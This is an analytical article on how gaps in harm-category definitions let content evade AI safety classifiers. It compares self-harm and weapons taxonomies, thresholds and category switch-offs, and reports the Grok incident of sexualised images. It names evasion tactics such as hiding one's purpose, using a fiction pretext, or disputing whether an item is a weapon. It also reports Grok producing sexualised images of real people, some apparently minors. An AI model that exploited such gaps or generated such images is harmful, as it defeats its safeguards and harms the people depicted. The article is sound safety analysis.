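# Ambiguous Harm Categories and the Evasion of AI Safety Classifiers

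## How a harm category becomes a filter

A safety classifier, or guard model, judges whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, breaks a safety policy. It is separate from the model that writes the answer. AI developers put classifiers around chatbots and image generators, and social networks run similar ones on posts. Most of them sort text or images into harm categories, which are classes of forbidden content such as weapons, harassment or self-harm. The categories and their definitions make up the classifier's taxonomy.

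A safety classifier can let harmful content through because it makes mistakes. Even when it works exactly as trained, it can miss content that the policy's writers meant to forbid but the category's wording leaves out. This omission is called a definitional gap. Wordings differ a good deal (published taxonomies give "weapons" several meanings), and anyone who wants forbidden help has a reason to look for requests that the wording does not cover. Gaps can open at any step between the policy and the working filter. Self-harm is a convenient category to follow through those steps because several organisations have published parts of the process.

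### From intention to action

A policy begins with what its writers want. For self-harm, they presumably want nobody to get encouragement or instructions to hurt themselves, and people who are struggling to remain free to talk about it. They then write a definition, and organisations that must have wanted much the same thing have worded theirs quite differently. OpenAI's definition, in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), covered content that "contains a graphic description or shows support for self-harm". The social network Bluesky, audited in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), has a label for content that promotes self-harm, "including graphic images, glorifying discussions, or triggering stories". Meta's policy for the first version of its guard model, Llama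 Guard (2023), covered statements that encourage, condone or enable self-harm. It also had a rule for answers: if a person hints at hurting themselves, any reply without links to health resources breaks the policy, "even if entirely supportive". A survivor's sober account of a bad year may well count as a triggering story under Bluesky's wording. OpenAI's wording would not cover it unless the account is graphic, and Meta's seems not to cover it.

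*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares writing rules for AI with drafting legislation. Legislative drafters sometimes choose a broad phrase deliberately, because people who disagree can each accept it on their own reading and because it adapts to cases nobody foresaw. Courts then have precedents, appeals and a record of the debate to help settle what the phrase means. The AI training methods the paper examines have no equivalent. A model given the rule "minimize harm" might apply it only to physical harm or also to emotional and reputational harm, and might switch between these readings unpredictably.

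Inside a company, the definition may not exist in one place. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco's harassment category started as a two-paragraph public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt embedded in software. The three contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Fuller policies are meant to prevent this by following a fixed structure. The policies behind *CoPE* (2025), a small model for labelling content, each contain a definition, criteria for violations, exceptions and some borderline examples.

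Annotators then apply the definition to examples, and their labels become the training data. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgment, which produces inconsistent labels that interfere with the model's training. They held regular sessions to go over disputed cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. But Berlin and Swanda argue that instructions detailed enough to settle the edge cases are too long for annotators to keep in mind, so they fall back on intuition anyway. Teams that borrow labelled data also adopt the policy behind it, which *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model, lists among the weaknesses of existing classifiers. Some categories also have very few examples to label. Only 0.04 percent of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled involved self-harm, so they started that category with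 texts they had generated using the language model GPT-3. The first classifier therefore learned the category partly from what GPT-3 tended to write about self-harm.

In the traditional design, the classifier learns only from these labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never has access to the policy and infers a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. This inference can go badly wrong. An early version of the classifier by Markov and colleagues scored the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, although no one had written a rule to that effect. A policy-reading classifier receives the written policy along with each item and judges by it, so it doesn't have to infer the boundary from examples, but it still depends on the policy's wording.

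Most classifiers output a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a violation. Meta left that choice to whoever used Llama Guard. Bluesky sends images to a commercial service, Hive, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual classes, and a set of fixed rules turns some of those scores into labels. In the published rules, the self-harm label applies from 0.96 upwards, so an image at 0.95 gets the same treatment as one at 0.05. Human judgment is more gradual. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a fixed cut-off for "tall" with a smooth curve, along which the probability of the word applying rises with height. Developers often choose the threshold for reasons other than the category's meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of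 WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which means the target refusal rate determined the boundary of the category.

The last step is deciding what to do with content the filter flags. By default, Bluesky covers self-harm content with a warning that users can click past, hides pornography, and shows nudity with a badge. An AI developer can block a request, log it, send it for closer review or pass it to another model. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it sent blocked biology questions to a less capable model, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

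The Bluesky audit shows how unsafe posts can go unlabelled at this last step. Singh and colleagues took 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled labelled ones and ran them through the published rules. The rules flagged 47. Among the other 289, two annotators found 36 that they considered unsafe. In 22 of the 36, Hive had given a relevant class a moderate score below the threshold; for self-harm the typical shortfall was 0.21. In the other 14, Hive had detected the content, scoring other classes at 0.80 or more, but Bluesky had no rule that used those classes. The published rules date from April 2024 and Bluesky may have changed them since, though they reproduced 311 of 336 labels that the live system had applied.

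Two further shifts are specific to self-harm. The written label mentions discussions and stories, but the automated rules score images and video frames, so a story in plain text presumably needs a human moderator. The label was also applied too broadly, to a group of posts with an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. Users had shared the photograph to protest against the erasure of slavery from history.

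### Ambiguity, vagueness, narrow scope and error

From outside, every miss looks alike: something harmful got through. The causes differ, and so do the repairs.

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. "Child", for example, can mean a young person or someone's offspring of any age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses this word to show that a speaker can remove an ambiguity by stating which sense they meant. Someone defining a harm category called "abuse" can likewise state that it means cruelty to people, not drug abuse.

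Vagueness is different, because a vague word has one meaning with no sharp edge. "No vehicles in the park" clearly bans cars and allows shoes, but it is unclear whether it bans skateboards. David Turner built an online game around this rule, and Luu's *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* reports 9,432 different sets of answers from 36,902 players. The most popular set had 11.7 percent support. Some of that spread arises because two players who differ on a single question count as holding different sets, and some of it concerns exceptions such as ambulances more than the edge of the word "vehicle". Still, many players thought the answers were obvious, and most of those players were in a minority. Careful readers may disagree about items near the edge of a vague term, called boundary cases, and investigation cannot settle them. Whoever writes the rule has to stipulate a line, which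 creates a new rule.

A definition that is too narrow can be clear and still leave something out. For example, a swimming pool's ban on glass bottles doesn't cover wine glasses, which are just as dangerous when they break on the tiles. The meaning of "bottle" is clear, but the rule needs to be expanded to include other glassware. A harm category with this kind of gap also needs a broader definition, because more training on the old labels would not add what the definition omits.

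Classifier error occurs when the rule covers a case but the classifier misses it, as when the pool attendant overlooks a bottle rolled up in a towel. Of the four failures, this is the only one that a better classifier alone can be expected to fix.

The type of failure is not always obvious. No rule acted on the 14 Bluesky posts because the software rules were too narrow, but the failure can look like classifier error when the posts are compared with the written label. Vagueness is also different from breadth, though the two are easy to confuse. "Prime number" covers infinitely many things but has no borderline cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

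### Ways to define a category

Authors of taxonomies have roughly five ways to mark off what they forbid:

- By list, as when a drugs policy names the banned substances. This leaves open whatever its authors did not think of, or what did not exist when they wrote it.
- By topic. The Fable 5 launch is an extreme case, with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. A topic leaves open which of the questions about it would do any harm.
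- By the kind of help given. Several of Meta's categories for Llama Guard turn on whether a statement "could help people" commit a crime, which leaves open how much detail amounts to help.
- By the user's purpose. Berlin and Swanda have a separate label for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm. The difficulty here is how to establish a purpose that the user does not state or lies about.
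- By severity. Markov and colleagues graded hateful content from neutral mentions of a group, through derogatory stereotypes, to calls for violence. A scale leaves open where on it the blocking should start.

Most definitions in use combine approaches. Meta's category for controlled substances has a list of examples and a test of whether the statement encourages or helps the activity, and it applies only where the activity is illegal. The choice of definition matters most for dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. The topic alone cannot separate the two. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes this point about the label "cyber", which fits an attack on a network and the defence of one equally well.

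### The unit judged

A definition also needs to specify a unit, the amount of material that receives a single verdict, because the same words can be permitted in one unit and forbidden in another. The smallest unit is one message. Larger units are an exchange (a request and its answer), a conversation (everything up to the present turn), and an account (a user's record over time).

Anthropic's classifiers used to examine requests and answers separately. The company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a classifier that judged each answer together with its request cut testers' successful attacks by more than half, but used 50 percent more compute. Berlin and Swanda judge the whole conversation, since harm can build up over many turns that look innocent individually. They also assess the user's intent separately from the content. Someone who asks a chatbot for a defamatory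 message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the model refuses. Someone who asks for a summary of a forum thread shows no such intent, but the summary may be full of harassment. A single label would not distinguish the two cases, although a company might want to block the summary and only log the request for the defamatory message.

Bluesky's moderators have more context than a single message provides, and the audit gives some idea of how much that context matters. The auditors, who read each post in isolation, agreed with Bluesky's labels on 90.9 percent of posts that opened a thread but only 71.5 percent of replies. They often noted that they needed to know what a reply was answering. Part of the gap arises because the replies were mostly in the more subjective categories. The label for rudeness had the lowest agreement, about 51 percent, and almost all of its posts were replies.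 But a somewhat smaller gap also appears among the labels for sexual and graphic images.

Accounts are the largest unit, and they received about 2.4 million of the 18.3 million labels that Bluesky applied in 2025. Purpose is often visible only at the account level, so a classifier that judges one message at a time mostly lacks the information it needs to apply a category defined by purpose.

### What a gap does to recall

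Recall is the share of truly forbidden items that a classifier catches. To see how a definitional gap affects it, split the forbidden items into those that the written definition includes and those that it leaves out. Call the included share the coverage, *c*. If the classifier catches a fraction *r_in* of the items inside the definition and *r_out* of those outside, then

true recall = *c* × *r_in* + (1 − *c*) × *r_out*

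The second term is rarely zero because items just outside a definition tend to resemble those inside it, so a classifier will flag some of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the definition covers 80 percent of the harmful requests it was meant to forbid, and that the classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests inside the definition and 10 percent of those outside it. True recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. If users discover that some requests get through and shift towards them until half of all harmful attempts fall outside the definition, recall drops to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525. Out of a thousand harmful attempts, 475 now get through, up from 220. Coverage depends on what people ask for as well as on how the definition is written, so it can fall even when the developer changes neither the classifier nor the definition.

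Even if the classifier caught every item inside the definition, recall would rise only from 0.525 to 0.55. Extending the definition to the missing half, and training the classifier to do as well there as elsewhere, would raise recall to 0.95.

The developer may not notice any of this. If the test set's labels come from the same definition, harmful items outside it are labelled harmless or left out, so measured recall is still 0.95. To find the true figure, the developer has to draw a random sample of traffic and ask people to judge it by what the policy was meant to forbid. The Bluesky auditors did something close to this, though they judged by the written labels. They considered 27 of 1,000 random posts harmful, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of those, a recall of 0.222, though 27 posts give only a rough estimate. Rarer harms require much more reading. At the rate Markov and colleagues reported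 for self-harm, a reviewer would have to read about 2,500 prompts to find one example. Developers therefore have good reason to test on collections of known harmful items instead, but those collections reflect the definition used to assemble them.

### The price of a wider category

Widening a category to close a gap, so that it covers anything its authors could have meant, mainly burdens harmless users because they far outnumber harmful ones. The content that a wider definition brings in shares vocabulary with related harmful material, but much of it comes from people such as students, journalists and security staff. Even a small rise in the false positive rate, the share of permitted items that a classifier wrongly flags, applies to nearly all traffic.

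*PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the formula for precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. With recall *R*, false positive rate *FPR* and a harmful share *r* of all traffic,

precision = (*R* × *r*) / (*R* × *r* + *FPR* × (1 − *r*))

At the 0.04 percent rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, a million prompts contain 400 harmful ones. If, again with invented numbers, a wider definition raises true recall from 0.78 to 0.95 and the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the classifier catches 380 of them instead of 312. It also flags about 5,000 harmless prompts instead of about 1,000. That is roughly 59 more wrongly flagged prompts for each of the 68 additional catches, and precision falls from 24 to 7 percent. Even very accurate systems can have low precision when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical case in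 *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence that stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly stops one benign interaction in a thousand has a precision of only 47.4 percent when one interaction in a thousand is an attack.

How many false positives a developer should accept depends on the harm. Berlin and Swanda note that customers switch off a moderation system that blocks too many legitimate conversations, and then it catches nothing. For Fable 5, Anthropic judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and knowingly accepted the false positives. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company has its classifiers block even though it knows they are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

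Better engineering can improve the tradeoff between catching harmful queries and refusing harmless ones. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, trained on data generated from a written constitution that defines what the category includes and excludes, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. The later system refuses 0.05 percent of them. Much of the improvement comes from using two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and it can flag broadly because flagged items go to a more thorough classifier instead of being refused immediately. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage. OpenAI does something similar for biology and self-harm, with a fast classifier that identifies the topic and a slower model that applies a detailed taxonomy. But if the second stage's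 definition leaves an item out, the system will still permit it, even when the first stage flags it.

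## What "weapons" means in published safety taxonomies

Most public taxonomies forbid some kind of help with weapons. They differ on which weapons, what kind of help, and which category that help belongs to.

### From one category to two

The first Llama Guard had a single weapons category, "Guns & Illegal Weapons". It covered statements that encourage, condone or could help with specific crimes involving guns or illegal weapons, and Meta gave explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons as examples. Help with an illegal pistol therefore got the same label as help with a nerve agent. Crimes such as arson and theft went into Criminal Planning, which applied only if an item fitted no other category.

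Meta's *Llama Guard 2* split the weapons category. Weapons of mass destruction got their own category, Indiscriminate Weapons, with nerve gas, anthrax and cluster munitions among the examples. Guns went to Non-Violent Crimes, which lists "weapons crimes" alongside fraud, burglary, drug trafficking and hacking. The only example given for weapons crimes is producing unlicensed firearms. Llama Guard 3 and 4 kept this arrangement.

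Llama Guard 4's categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. An early version, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), put "dangerous weapons" under non-violent crimes, in a subcategory for illegal, highly regulated or unregistered items that also included prohibited wildlife and fake goods. It excluded answers that merely describe such crimes, and acts that normally bring only a municipal fine. Llama Guard 4's definitions have no such exclusions. The current MLCommons taxonomy, AILuminate, defines indiscriminate weapons as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons (CBRNE), and classes the illegal manufacture of firearms as a non-violent crime. These definitions are reproduced by the AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions.

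With two categories, an operator can refuse anything related to nerve agents and only log questions about guns. But no category is specifically about guns any more, which matters when somebody edits the list.

Other companies classify weapons differently. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), which presents a taxonomy and dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, puts guns and illegal weapons in one category, and *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) keeps it. OpenAI's free moderation models for developers have 13 categories, none of them for weapons. The word appears once, in "illicit/violent", which covers advice on illicit acts that also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. The filters on Microsoft's Azure cloud service put weapons under Violence, which includes language that "describes weapons, guns, and related entities", and grade that language safe, low, medium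 or high. Google's filters for its Gemini models don't have a weapons category either. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compares the definitions in 17 taxonomies and benchmarks, and the closest category it gives for Gemini is "dangerous".

| Taxonomy | Where guns go | Where CBRNE weapons go | What the text has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama Guard 1 | Guns & Illegal Weapons | Same category | Encourage, condone or possibly help with a specific crime |
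| Meta, Llama Guard 2 and 3 | Non-Violent Crimes | Indiscriminate Weapons | Guns: enable, encourage or excuse a crime. CBRNE: enable creation |
| NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 | Non-Violent Crimes | Indiscriminate Weapons | Guns: enable, encourage or endorse a crime. CBRNE: enable, encourage or endorse creation |
| AI Alliance, AILuminate | Non-Violent Crimes | Indiscriminate Weapons | Guns: encourage a crime. CBRNE: enable, encourage or endorse creation and use |
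| Ghosh and colleagues, Aegis | Guns and Illegal Weapons | Same category | Assist or encourage; for firearms, also discuss |
| OpenAI, moderation models | No category; a mention in "illicit/violent" | No category | Give advice or instruction on an illicit act |
| Microsoft, Azure | Violence | Violence | Describe weapons; severity decides the rest |
| Egal and Taskin, on Gemini | Dangerous | Dangerous | Promote, facilitate or encourage harmful acts |

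The Aegis rule against discussing firearms is probably a mistake. Most Aegis categories list what a model should not do, then what it can do. The weapons category has only the first list, which ends with "Discuss firearms and the arguments for and against firearm ownership." Since Aegis permits discussion of violence, crime and drugs, this item looks like it belongs in a second list whose heading is missing. But Ghosh and colleagues used the policy text with this item in it to fine-tune their versions of Llama Guard, so the rule they gave those models forbids debate about gun control.

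### Company policies and classifier labels

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which set out what customers may do with its models and have been in force since 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". The ban applies even to lawful work, so an engineer at a licensed manufacturer who uses a model to design a new hunting rifle would need one of the exceptions that OpenAI grants case by case. Yet none of the 13 moderation categories fits the engineer's request, because the work is lawful, procures nothing and depicts no violence. A novelist's battle scene falls under the moderation category for violence, but nothing in the usage policies appears to forbid it.

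Some of this mismatch is intentional. OpenAI provides the moderation models so that developers can enforce their own applications' policies, and tells them to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocks. It has other safeguards for its own products. But a developer who uses the models to keep customers within OpenAI's rules has no label for much of the weapons clause. The labels also change less often than the policy. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) dates from September 2024, and OpenAI has revised its usage policies three times since. On OpenAI's public test data, "illicit/violent" was also among the weaker categories. It scored 0.725 on a measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.875 for "violence" and 0.950 for "sexual".

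Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons, whether or not the work is legal. It also prohibits targeting software, arming drones, and any acquisition of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It forbids buying and selling other weapons only when doing so is illegal. Asking for help choosing a hunting rifle to buy lawfully therefore complies with Anthropic's policy but, on a literal reading, breaches OpenAI's.

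Under the policy, a block by Anthropic's real-time safeguards does not in itself indicate a violation, which is consistent with the deliberate safety margin around its biology classifiers. The safeguards cover only selected domains, and the chemical weapons classifier uses a separate constitution. A request can therefore violate the weapons clause when no filter is designed to catch it, and enforcement then depends on the model refusing or on Anthropic monitoring accounts. Anthropic may also change the restrictions in contracts with government customers, so whether a request is permitted can depend on who the customer is.

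Policy categories and classifier categories also describe different things. In a study of how chatbots respond to children who disclose abuse, Egal and Taskin sorted 144 category definitions by what they describe. They found that 104 described the model's output and 25 described the user's intent. All 14 headings of Anthropic's policy were about intent, and all 14 Llama Guard categories were about output. But Llama Guard also screens users' prompts. A question by itself doesn't enable anybody to build a weapon, so to apply the definition to a prompt, the classifier has to estimate what an answer would enable.

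Meta stated that the first Llama Guard taxonomy was meant to demonstrate the method and did not necessarily reflect the company's internal policies. Operators who used the default categories were therefore applying an example taxonomy, and its weapons label may not have matched Meta's policy.

### Reading the definitions word by word

These definitions run to a sentence or two, and a user who wants a particular verdict can exploit whatever they leave unsettled.

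The word "weapon" is itself ambiguous. Llama Guard 1 covered guns and *illegal* weapons, which leaves out a crossbow where crossbows are legal. Llama Guard 4's definition counts explosives as indiscriminate weapons only if they are high-yield, and a small homemade bomb arguably isn't. The classifier seems to apply the category more broadly, because in the sample code that NVIDIA publishes with the model, a plain question about making a bomb is labeled Indiscriminate Weapons. That result is desirable, but an operator can't tell from the definition how far the broader reading extends. Llama Guard 2 and 3 introduced their examples with "include, but are not limited to", whereas Llama Guard 4 has "including" and five numbered types, which a literal reader could take as the complete list. A user can also ask about a component with ordinary uses and insist that it isn't a weapon. Anthropic's policy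 addresses this by naming components, precursors and delivery mechanisms, but some of those are also used in harmless products.

Whether a weapon is "illegal" or "unlicensed" depends on facts outside the conversation. British law treats pepper spray as a prohibited weapon, while shops in much of the United States sell it openly. A classifier that receives only the text can't determine the user's location, age or licence status, or verify what the user claims about them. "Unlicensed firearms" is hard to apply even when the country is known. US federal law requires a licence from businesses that make guns for sale, but generally not from people who make one for themselves, and some states add further restrictions. The same instructions could therefore help with a crime or a legal hobby, depending on the reader. An operator who presumes the act is illegal will block gunsmiths and collectors,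 while one who presumes it is legal will permit anyone who doesn't mention the law. OpenAI's policy and most of Anthropic's weapons clause avoid the problem by dropping the legal condition, but they also forbid some lawful work.

The verbs set different thresholds for how much help is too much. "Could help", from Llama Guard 1, sets a low threshold, since a chemistry textbook could help. "Enable" suggests that the answer makes something newly possible, and a user can argue that information available in any library enables nothing. "Endorse" is about attitude. Llama Guard 4's definition covers answers that endorse the creation of nuclear weapons, so it could apply to an essay arguing that the United States was right to build the atomic bomb. That essay falls outside the equivalent definition that Meta published for Llama Guard 3, which covers only content that enables their creation. The difference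 is easy to overlook, and Egal and Taskin list the two versions as identical.

AILuminate covers both the creation and use of CBRNE weapons, while Llama Guard 4 covers only their creation. Under Llama Guard 4, help with using an existing weapon would have to count as a violent crime, presumably terrorism. That classification is reasonable, provided the operator has left the Violent Crimes category switched on.

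Purpose can mean what an object is for or what the user wants it for. Anthropic's policy uses the first meaning when it covers systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". An earlier wording, preserved by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas in *Anthropic Usage Policy*, covered systems designed to cause "harm to or loss of human life". Pepper spray is designed to hurt people without killing them, so it fits the earlier phrase better, although both versions also ban "weapons" outright, which could include it. Aegis uses the second meaning. Its rule against assisting weapons crimes applies "especially when the person indicates that they may act on the information", so users benefit from hiding their purpose or inventing a harmless one, such as research for a thriller. Llama Guard 1 had a similar weakness because it required a link to "specific crimes". But its definition ended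 with "instructions on how to create or use them", which a strict reader could apply to an ordinary lesson at a shooting range.

### Five harmless requests

The effect of these wordings is easier to see in requests that most people would want a chatbot to answer. Suppose users ask how to clean a hunting rifle, whether a traveller may carry pepper spray abroad, and how to make a blunt replica sword to hang on the wall. A student asks why poison gas didn't decide the First World War, and a novelist asks for a battle scene. The verdicts below are based on the written definitions, including those of neighbouring categories such as violence, and a trained classifier may behave differently.

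| Definition | Rifle care | Pepper-spray law | Replica sword | Poison-gas history | Battle scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Llama Guard 4 | Allowed | Unclear: may be legal advice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Aegis | Flagged | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Flagged if vivid |
| OpenAI moderation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Flagged if it depicts deaths | Flagged |
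| Azure, default setting | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Flagged if graphic |
| OpenAI usage policies | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anthropic usage policy | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed unless it glorifies gore |

The definitions differ most in how they treat rifle cleaning. Azure's "safe" level explicitly includes hunting, shooting sports and the technical specifications of guns, while Aegis, as written, prohibits any discussion of firearms. Under OpenAI's usage policies, whether help with cleaning a rifle is allowed depends on whether cleaning counts as using it.

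The problem with the pepper-spray question is legal advice, not weapons. Llama Guard 4's Specialized Advice category covers specialised legal advice, which could include an answer about what a traveller may carry. The category also covers answers that indicate dangerous objects are safe, so a remark that an unloaded rifle is safe to clean might count. Anthropic's policy also has extra requirements for legal advice, but it exempts general explanations of what a law says.

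Whether the two usage policies forbid making the sword depends on whether a blunt replica is a weapon, since both forbid developing weapons and neither defines the word. Azure rates non-realistic weapons "safe" and weapons on display "low", so a photograph of the finished sword would raise the question again, because a good replica is designed to look realistic.

Azure passes the history question because it classes history as safe. But Microsoft rates historical references to genocide and the Holocaust "medium", even when they endorse nothing, and medium is the lowest level its default settings block. Azure might therefore block a school essay on gas in the death camps, though it would pass one on gas in the trenches. Definitions treat the battle scene differently depending on whether they cover what a text depicts or what it helps people do. OpenAI's violence category covers depiction, and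 the worked example in its documentation is a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8.

Classifiers also make errors of their own. In tests on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones, averaged over 13 categories. The tests used an in-house dataset. NVIDIA's page omits comparisons with competitors because they typically follow different policies.

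In Aegis, annotators label an item "Needs Caution" when they lack the context to decide whether it is safe. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of Llama Guard to treat such items as unsafe and another to treat them as safe, then compared the two on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The stricter version scored higher on the Aegis test set (0.85 against 0.76), while the more permissive version scored higher on OpenAI's test data (0.77 against 0.68). The best way to treat doubtful items seems to depend on whose policy the labels follow.

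### When an operator switches off a category

Operators can edit most of these taxonomies. Llama Guard receives its categories in the prompt, where operators can delete or rewrite them, and Azure has an "Off" setting for each category. Operators presumably make these changes most often after a run of false positives, and the side effects depend on what else the category covered.

Suppose the makers of a war game switch off Azure's Violence filter for their chatbot because it keeps flagging battle scenes. The Violence category also covers weapons, terrorism, stalking and bullying. Hate and Fairness also covers bullying, but no other category mentions weapons or terrorism, so the chatbot loses its filter for both. Raising the threshold would be better, since it would admit most fictional violence and still flag plans for an attack. The operator has to read the setting labels carefully, because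 Microsoft's documentation calls the setting that flags the most content the "least restrictive" and the one that flags the least the "most restrictive".

A company that trains fraud investigators might remove the Non-Violent Crimes category from Llama Guard 4 because its staff regularly ask about scams. That would also remove the only category that mentions illegal guns. Despite its name, Indiscriminate Weapons doesn't cover firearms. Violent Crimes would cover a planned shooting, but probably not a request to make a gun that mentions no victim.

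In the first Llama Guard, the catch-all category, Criminal Planning, could partly fill the gap left by removing the weapons category, depending on how the operator removed it. If the operator deleted the weapons category from the prompt, Criminal Planning should have covered gun crimes, because they no longer fitted any other category. If the operator left it in the prompt and had the software ignore its flags, the classifier would still have flagged gun crimes under weapons, and the software would have discarded those flags. Even deleting the category works only if a model trained on one list of categories will follow an edited one.

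Category codes can also change meaning between versions. In Llama Guard 2, S8 was Indiscriminate Weapons and S9 was Hate. Meta then added a defamation category earlier in the list, so in Llama Guard 3 and 4, S8 is Intellectual Property and S9 is Indiscriminate Weapons. If an operator had set their software to ignore S9 because the hate category was too sensitive, and upgraded without changing that rule, the software would ignore flags for indiscriminate weapons, including nerve gas.

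Shortening a definition can also leave content out of every category. Akka's *Hazard reference*, part of the documentation for a tool that tests AI systems, gives each AILuminate category one line. The line for non-violent crimes lists fraud, hacking, defamation and cybercrime, and the weapons line covers only CBRNE, so illegal firearms are in neither. A team that wrote its test cases from these summaries could easily have none about guns, and its results would not show that anything was missing.

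When categories overlap, a classifier can still flag some content after an operator switches one of them off. One Aegis example, an exchange about sending a bomb to someone, carries both the weapons and criminal planning labels, so it would still be flagged if either category were switched off. MLCommons instead wrote rules in v0.5 to keep categories apart, such as labelling any crime that involves violence as a violent crime. This keeps the statistics for each category separate, but an item with only one label is no longer flagged once its category is off. Overlap can also frustrate an operator who switches off a category to stop false positives, since a neighbouring category may produce them too. Aegis also has an "Other" category, where annotators describe harms that fit nowhere else in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues derived nine further categories from those descriptions.

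Before switching off a category, operators can test the effect, rather than infer it from the definitions alone, by running known harmful items the category has caught through the classifier with only the remaining categories. If the classifier labels an item safe, the remaining categories don't cover it.

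## Grok and the line between nudity and revealing clothing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. xAI, which developed Grok and owned X, had just given the chatbot a picture-editing feature, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. Many of the results showed people in swimwear or underwear rather than fully nude. The incident therefore looks like a definitional gap, since a filter built to catch nudity would let images of people in bikinis through.

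Users of X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted, and it posted the result publicly. Lawfare notes that the person who had posted the photograph was notified of each response. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and on 14 January it announced a rule about revealing clothing.

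### What xAI's policy forbade

The acceptable use policy that xAI (2025) put into effect on 2 January 2025 was probably still in force a year later. Its two clauses on sexual images forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and "the sexualization or exploitation of children".

These clauses set different thresholds. "Pornographic" sets a high one, and few people would apply the word to a picture of a woman in a bikini. A sexual pose might change their minds, but careful readers would disagree about how sexual the pose must be. The clause on children has a lower threshold, because a picture can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

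Other parts of the policy could also apply. It forbade users to violate a person's privacy or right to publicity, break the law, or harm people. A woman whose photograph strangers had altered could reasonably argue that they had done all three. But a filter can't easily enforce these clauses, since they depend on local law and on what the woman had agreed to. The policy set rules for users, who risked losing their accounts, but did not describe what Grok would refuse or which categories its filters used.

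### How many images, and of what

Three organisations measured the flood, and each counted something different.

*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a report by the French non-profit AI Forensics, summarises an analysis of 20,000 images that the Grok account generated between 25 December and 1 January. According to figures quoted by Lawfare, 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal attire, 81 percent of the people in those images appeared to be women, and 2 percent of all images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Women in minimal attire therefore made up roughly 43 percent of the sample.

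The Times took its total of 4.4 million posts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It then ran 525,000 of the images, from the first week of January, through two AI models. One identified images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. Journalists checked a selection by hand. The Times conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The article links to OpenAI's documentation for its moderation models, so the second model was presumably one of those, in which case the estimate depends on OpenAI's definition of sexual content.

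The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok produced from 29 December to 8 January. It classed about 65 percent as sexualised, which implies just over three million sexualised images in total. Its definition covered sexual poses and revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, among other things. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone could change that estimate by about a fifth in either direction, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty.

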